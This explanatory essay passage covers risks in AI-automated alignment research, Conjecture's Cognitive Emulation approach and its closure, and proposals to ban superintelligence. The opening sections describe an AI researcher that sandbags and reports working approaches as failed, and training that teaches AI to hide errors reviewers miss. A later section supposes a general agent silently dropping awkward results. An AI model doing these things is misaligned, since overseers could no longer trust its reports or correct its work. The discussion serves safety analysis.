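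Claude was at least trying to get a high score in that experiment. A less willing AI researcher could secretly do worse work than it was capable of. For example, a model with ethical doubts about an assignment, such as teaching other models to evade monitors, might not object. It might instead abandon a solution that works and report that the approach failed.

An open refusal would be easier to deal with, since the developers would lose some research but know that the AI hadn't done it. Frequent refusals would still slow automated alignment research, because a lot of safety work involves deliberately building badly behaved models.

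Developers could try to catch silent underperformance by giving the model the same task twice, described once as safety research and once as capabilities research, and comparing the results. This works only if they can grade the answers, and a team working on a new alignment problem often could not. If the AI reported that a promising approach had failed, the team would probably believe it and drop the approach, since researchers put much less effort into checking failures than successes.

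### Can honest AI researchers mislead people?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2026 that automated alignment research could mislead people even if no AI sabotaged it. Training could unintentionally cause this if a company rewarded an AI that does research whenever human reviewers approved its papers. The AI would learn to avoid the mistakes reviewers catch but not the ones they miss, and it would earn extra reward for missed mistakes that make a result look stronger. After enough training, most of its remaining errors would be ones that reviewers don't notice.

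Small errors can also add up. Suppose the case for releasing a powerful model depends on twenty research results, each 95% likely to be sound. If the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are sound is about 36% (0.95²⁰). A reviewer could therefore have good reason to trust each result but not the case as a whole.

AI researchers are unlikely to make independent errors, though. Thousands of copies of one model have the same training and probably the same blind spots, and they may all use the same faulty measuring tool. The next table keeps each result at 95% and changes only how the errors arise:

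| How errors arise | Chance that all 20 are sound | Chance that all 20 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 36% | Practically zero |
| 4% chance of a flaw that ruins everything, plus about a 1% chance of a separate mistake in each result | 78% | 4% |
| Only from one shared flaw | 95% | 5% |

In every row, one result in twenty is wrong on average. When results share errors, all twenty are more likely to be right, which helps if the case needs every one of them. But there is also a real chance that they all fail together, and a company with several safeguards is relying on that not happening.

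Errors that AI reviewers share do the most damage to checking. If three reviewers each miss a certain kind of flaw 10% of the time, independently, all three will miss it once in a thousand cases. If they have the same blind spot, all three will miss it once in ten, and their agreement will make people more confident than they should be. But a person who finds a shared flaw in one result knows to look for it in the others. That person has to be able to recognize the flaw, and probably can't rely on another copy of the same model to point it out.

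The same problem affects alignment methods. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven methods, including human feedback, interpretability and debate between AIs, with seven ways they can fail, to see how much the failures overlap. If all seven methods failed under the same conditions, using them together would protect people no better than using one. Companies can seek more independent checks from human experts, other developers' models and formal proofs. But models from different developers learn from much of the same text, and a proof covers only what someone has managed to state formally.

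## What did Conjecture propose to build instead, and what became of it?

Conjecture wanted to build AI whose limits people understood before they switched it on, and then to use that AI for alignment research. Its February 2023 post *Cognitive Emulation* introduced this approach, also called CoEm, and described the goal as "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". The company thought such systems would be far simpler to build than an aligned AGI and would be a useful step towards a full solution to alignment.

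### What is a bounded system?

A system is predictably boundable if its builders can work out in advance what it won't be able to do. The maker of a pocket calculator knows it can't send an email, because it has no parts that could do so. Nobody can be that sure about what a large language model can't do. Conjecture pointed out that people discovered many of GPT-3's abilities only long after its release.

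Testing does not solve this, because a firm limit has to come from knowing how the system works. If testers ask a model to break into a computer 1,000 times and it fails every time, they can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, a million attempts would still produce about 3,000 break-ins. The calculation also assumes that users will ask in the same ways as the testers.

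Conjecture used the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone understanding how. Most of modern machine learning is Magic, and so is a lot of human intuition. Companies usually make models more capable by adding more of it. Conjecture wanted to use as little Magic as possible and to keep track of where it was. Conjecture compared this to Rust, a programming language that prevents certain memory errors by default. Programmers who want to do without that protection have to label the code "unsafe", so everybody knows where to look for those errors.

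The rest of the system would follow the steps of human thought, but Conjecture did not want to simulate neurons. Each step could run on a neural network or on ordinary code, as long as it produced what a person would logically produce, with nothing unexplained going on in the background.

Conjecture wanted the AI to work in human-like steps so that its limits would be predictable, because people know a lot about what other people can do. A bank's security rules, for example, assume that no clerk can read every customer's file in a minute. Many laws depend on similar assumptions, which would still hold for an AI that kept to human abilities. Its failures would also tend to be ones people recognised. As a test, Conjecture suggested that you should be able to replace the people in any scheme with CoEms without drastically changing how the scheme behaves.

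Conjecture did not claim that human minds are inherently safe, and it warned that a malicious or careless user could still cause a disaster. According to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a collection of short summaries of his interviews and writings, Leahy distinguished between a system that does what its user asks within known limits and one that also refuses harmful requests. Conjecture was attempting only the first, which he thought was easier.

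### How would it do a piece of research?

Suppose a team wants to know whether training a chatbot to admit uncertainty also makes it flatter users less. The team could give the whole question to one general agent. In a later web page, *Cognitive Emulation*, Conjecture called this sort of design the risky "default" path. On that path, developers train one very powerful model as the core, make it as general as possible, and then give it tools and an open environment. Conjecture's own method was to train models for specific, predictable tasks and build the system from components, using language models sparingly.

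For this question, the two designs might work as follows:

| Stage | One general agent | Separate parts |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The agent chooses it and can change it later | One model proposes it, a person approves it, and no later part can change it |
| Reading | The agent searches the open internet | A search tool returns papers from a fixed library |
| Experiment | The agent writes code and runs it straight away | A coding model writes a short program, and a person reads it before it runs |
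| Running | The agent can start further jobs | Ordinary software runs the program on a fixed budget and pauses if it tries anything else |
| Analysis | The agent can choose a method after seeing the results | Ordinary code applies the method agreed at the start |
| Report | The agent writes up what it considers important | A writing model gets the full results, and a person can trace each claim back to them |

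People could supervise the general agent too, by reading its log and any reasoning it wrote down, restricting its access, or switching it off. But one network makes all the important choices, so if the agent dropped an awkward result, the log might show only that it had moved on to another analysis.

The second system lets people intervene before the code runs, while it runs and afterwards. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) later identified the same three points. Some of the protection, such as the fixed library and budget, is ordinary security that a company could also apply to a general agent. The separate parts add further protection because no single model controls the whole study.

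This approach makes the system less flexible, because somebody has to know in advance which steps the research needs, and good researchers often change the question halfway through. A system that could choose its own steps and revise the question would be more useful, but its builders would know less about what it might do.

### How did this differ from Superalignment?

Conjecture did plan to have AI do alignment research. It hoped that powerful systems that stayed within human limits would greatly speed up work on formal alignment methods for superintelligence, and on epistemology, the study of how people come to know things. It wanted to end the most dangerous period before anyone deployed an AGI. One reader commented on the post that they were struggling to see how this differed from building aligned AI to align AI.

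The main difference is that OpenAI's plan needed an AI researcher aligned well enough to rely on, while Conjecture's needed one that could not do much harm whatever it was inclined to do. If Conjecture's plan worked, developers could use such a system before they had solved alignment, which would avoid the circularity that Leahy objects to.

The plans are otherwise alike, and people would still have to judge the research. Inspecting the reasoning would help, but a reader can follow every step of an argument and still miss a false assumption at the start.

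Leahy's own argument about dangerous abilities is also a problem for the proposal. One commenter suspected that any system able to advance alignment would already be dangerous. Another thought that a single human-level system running at human speed would be too weak to matter, since a company could hire a person instead. The proposal therefore needs a system that gets far more research done than a person but has no general ability to act in the world. AI systems that prove difficult theorems suggest that research skill can exist without that general ability. But their developers mostly built them by adding Magic, so they provide little evidence that Conjecture's method would have worked.

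Leahy's more recent views also count against the proposal. In his April 2026 essay, *You can only build safe ASI if ASI is globally banned*, he warns that a project to build safe ASI will learn to build unsafe ASI first. That warning would also apply to a project that used bounded systems to do the work.

### Would the limits hold?

Limiting what one CoEm can do does not limit what many copies can do together. Commenters noted that a company could run many CoEms at once, each thinking much faster than a human. A thousand copies at a thousand times human speed would do a million years of thinking in a year, and nobody has seen how human-like minds behave under those conditions. Conjecture wrote that it did not expect human thinking to stay safe through, for example, 100,000 years of self-improvement, but that users would understand the system well enough not to leave the human range by accident.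 One commenter reported hearing from someone at Conjecture that the system was meant to be safe at human speed.

Proper checking would slow it down anyway. If a person needs an hour to check all six stages of the study above, and each copy of the system completes a study every hour, a thousand copies would need a thousand full-time reviewers. A company would be tempted to skip most of the checks, and would then have something much closer to the general agent.

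The human-like reasoning might also be only apparent, because a language model can write a sensible explanation for an answer it reached in some other way. *Lessons from Connor Leahy* reports that he wanted a CoEm to give its user a causal trace, with explanations that people could check against what the system had done. Dividing the system into separate parts makes this checking easier. If the coding model receives only the written hypothesis, the hypothesis does affect what happens next. But this does not explain why the first model proposed that hypothesis.

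Human reasoning may not be a good model for transparency either. Conjecture wanted AI to be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". A commenter who plays chess replied that people find good moves mostly through an intuition they cannot explain. A faithful copy of a human player would then have Magic at the most important step. Conjecture had already conceded that intuition was Magic, and it promised only to minimise and track it.

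Even if people understand every part of a system, they may not understand the whole. Alfour had raised a similar worry in his debate with Christiano two months earlier. Leahy and Alfour later gave the example of Voyager, a system they admired. It uses GPT-4 to play Minecraft by writing small programs, which later programs can reuse. Anyone who knows JavaScript can read them. The early programs had clear purposes, such as making a chest, but Voyager later wrote clumsy, overlapping ones with names like "mineFiveCoalOresV2". Leahy and Alfour saw preventing this sprawl as a central problem for their own approach.

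### Could it have competed?

Conjecture published few technical details, explaining that most other developers were racing to build AI that was as powerful and general as possible. Several readers found this frustrating. One wrote that the post sounded like a wish and not a research agenda, and another asked why a company would hold back methods for controlling powerful AI. A reasonable answer is that a method for combining weak parts into a strong system would be useful to anyone who wanted a strong system. But secrecy prevented outsiders from judging whether the idea was any good, and made a larger company less likely to adopt it.

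Conjecture admitted that its route to AGI would be slower. It compared its approach to Deep Blue, a chess program that needed a lot of specially designed human work, and the mainstream approach to AlphaZero, which taught itself and was far stronger. One commenter guessed that the project would take 10–15 years, while mainstream AI would become catastrophically dangerous in about five. The commenter had in mind AI modelled closely on the brain, which was not quite what Conjecture proposed. But the worry about speed was justified, as Claude's growing share of Anthropic's own AI research shows.

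Conjecture hoped that customers would value reliability. According to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, the company expected a CoEm to be worse than a leading chatbot at some creative tasks but better at carrying out a fixed sequence of steps. Leahy and Alfour also argued that emulating human thinking would be extremely valuable commercially, because the whole economy already runs on it.

### What did Conjecture actually build?

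Leahy (2024), in *2 Years*, described a company that had grown from 7 people to 20, built language models and advised politicians. In December 2024 he and Alfour published the roadmap, which presented the idea as "cognitive software". By this they meant programs for the kind of job you could describe on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern. They wanted developers to be able to test and repair these programs piece by piece, as they do with good conventional software. The roadmap had five phases:

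1. Build the basic tools. Conjecture had made Tactics, a platform on which a developer could write a small AI program, in as little as one line, and put it online.
2. Design a programming language for AI. Conjecture's was called CTAC, and combined ordinary code with instructions to a language model. One planned feature would look at what a program had just done and, if something seemed wrong, pause it until a person had checked.
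3. Add more tasks of similar difficulty without letting the system sprawl as Voyager did.
4. Take on harder tasks by teaching a model one piece of knowledge at a time, checking what it had learned from each and undoing any step that went wrong.
5. Combine all this into cognitive emulation.

The fourth phase matters most for boundedness. Leahy and Alfour thought it hopeless to work out everything an existing language model knows. Ideally, they would start with an "empty" model, one that had learned patterns but no facts, and add only what it needed. They could then say what had gone into it and how it had generalised. They couldn't afford to make one, so they worked on fine-tuning existing models, whose contents nobody fully knows. A part built by fine-tuning might be more predictable, but it would still contain most of the Magic that the original proposal was meant to remove.

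Tactics and CTAC were products that people could try, though Leahy and Alfour called CTAC an early proof of concept. On its product page, *Tactics*, Conjecture advertised the platform as "the foundation of Cognitive Emulation" and told customers they could review every step. Leahy and Alfour reported significant progress on the fourth phase and some work on the fifth, but gave no results and left their account of human thinking "for another day".

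Conjecture never publicly demonstrated a system that was bounded in the sense described in its 2023 post. A convincing demonstration would have listed what the system could not do and explained why, and outside experts would then have spent a few months trying to make it do those things. The company also never showed a CoEm doing useful alignment research, so the idea remains largely untested.

### Why did it close?

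According to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, Leahy announced in a March 2026 essay, *Conjecture: A Retrospective*, that Conjecture had ended after a 2025 product pivot. The collection links the pivot to limited funding and commercial competition, but it does not attribute that interpretation to Leahy.

In the same essay, Leahy said he had started Conjecture partly because a group of volunteers like EleutherAI could not sustain long-term safety research. The company tried several technical approaches before it settled on cognitive emulation. He still wanted technology to improve people's lives, but thought it had developed much faster than the institutions needed to govern it, so he chose to work on policy next.

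Critics who worried about faster rivals would have predicted the closure, although a small company can fail even with a good idea. Leahy and Alfour had seen the difficulty themselves, and in their roadmap they assumed that the world would choose not to go straight for superintelligence. Without that choice, a slower and safer method had little chance of being ready in time.

### Can a legal ban do better?

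Leahy was already asking for legal limits while he ran Conjecture. In remarks at the House of Lords in 2023, he proposed making developers liable for damage their systems cause, capping the computing power used to train a model, and requiring a tested way to shut down powerful systems. At ControlAI he now campaigns for an international ban with monitoring.

The ban would be narrower than some other proposals for restraining AI. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour reject both policies. They argue that a halt to building new data centres in the United States would not directly address the risk and would still leave people able to build dangerous AI. They want the law to prohibit superintelligence itself.

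On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026), violators could face up to 20 years in prison, much as they can for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The same day, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

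The bill is unlikely to pass soon because Sanders is an independent, Casar is a Democrat, and Republicans control both chambers. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Any law of this kind also needs a definition of superintelligence that a court can apply before anyone has built one. A definition based on ability describes what the campaigners fear, but prosecutors might be able to prove that a system met it only once the system existed. A limit on computing power is easier to enforce in advance, but computing power is a rough guide to what a model can do. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk proposing a treaty, the speaker admits that nobody knows where the dangerous line is, and takes this as a reason to stop soon instead of going right up to it.

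The main objection is that a ban may not be enforceable worldwide. An American law would not stop a Chinese company, and those calling for a treaty accept that it would have to cover the whole world. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe applications.

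Leahy thinks governments could monitor a ban because advanced AI depends on large, visible data centres and on chips from a few suppliers. This is a good argument for the next few years, but it weakens if researchers keep finding more efficient methods. Suppose building a superintelligence takes 32,000 chips today and the number halves every year. After five years it would take only 1,000, which would be far easier to hide. A lasting ban would therefore have to restrict some research as well as large training runs, and research would be much harder for inspectors to monitor.

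Leahy and Gabe Alfour have criticised people who want AGI development to stop but campaign for something milder because they consider a halt infeasible. Leahy and Alfour are right that a policy stays infeasible if everyone who wants it keeps quiet. But open support in one country does not ensure that others will comply. A government that suspects a rival of secretly continuing has a strong reason to continue too, so a halt would need inspections that each side trusts.
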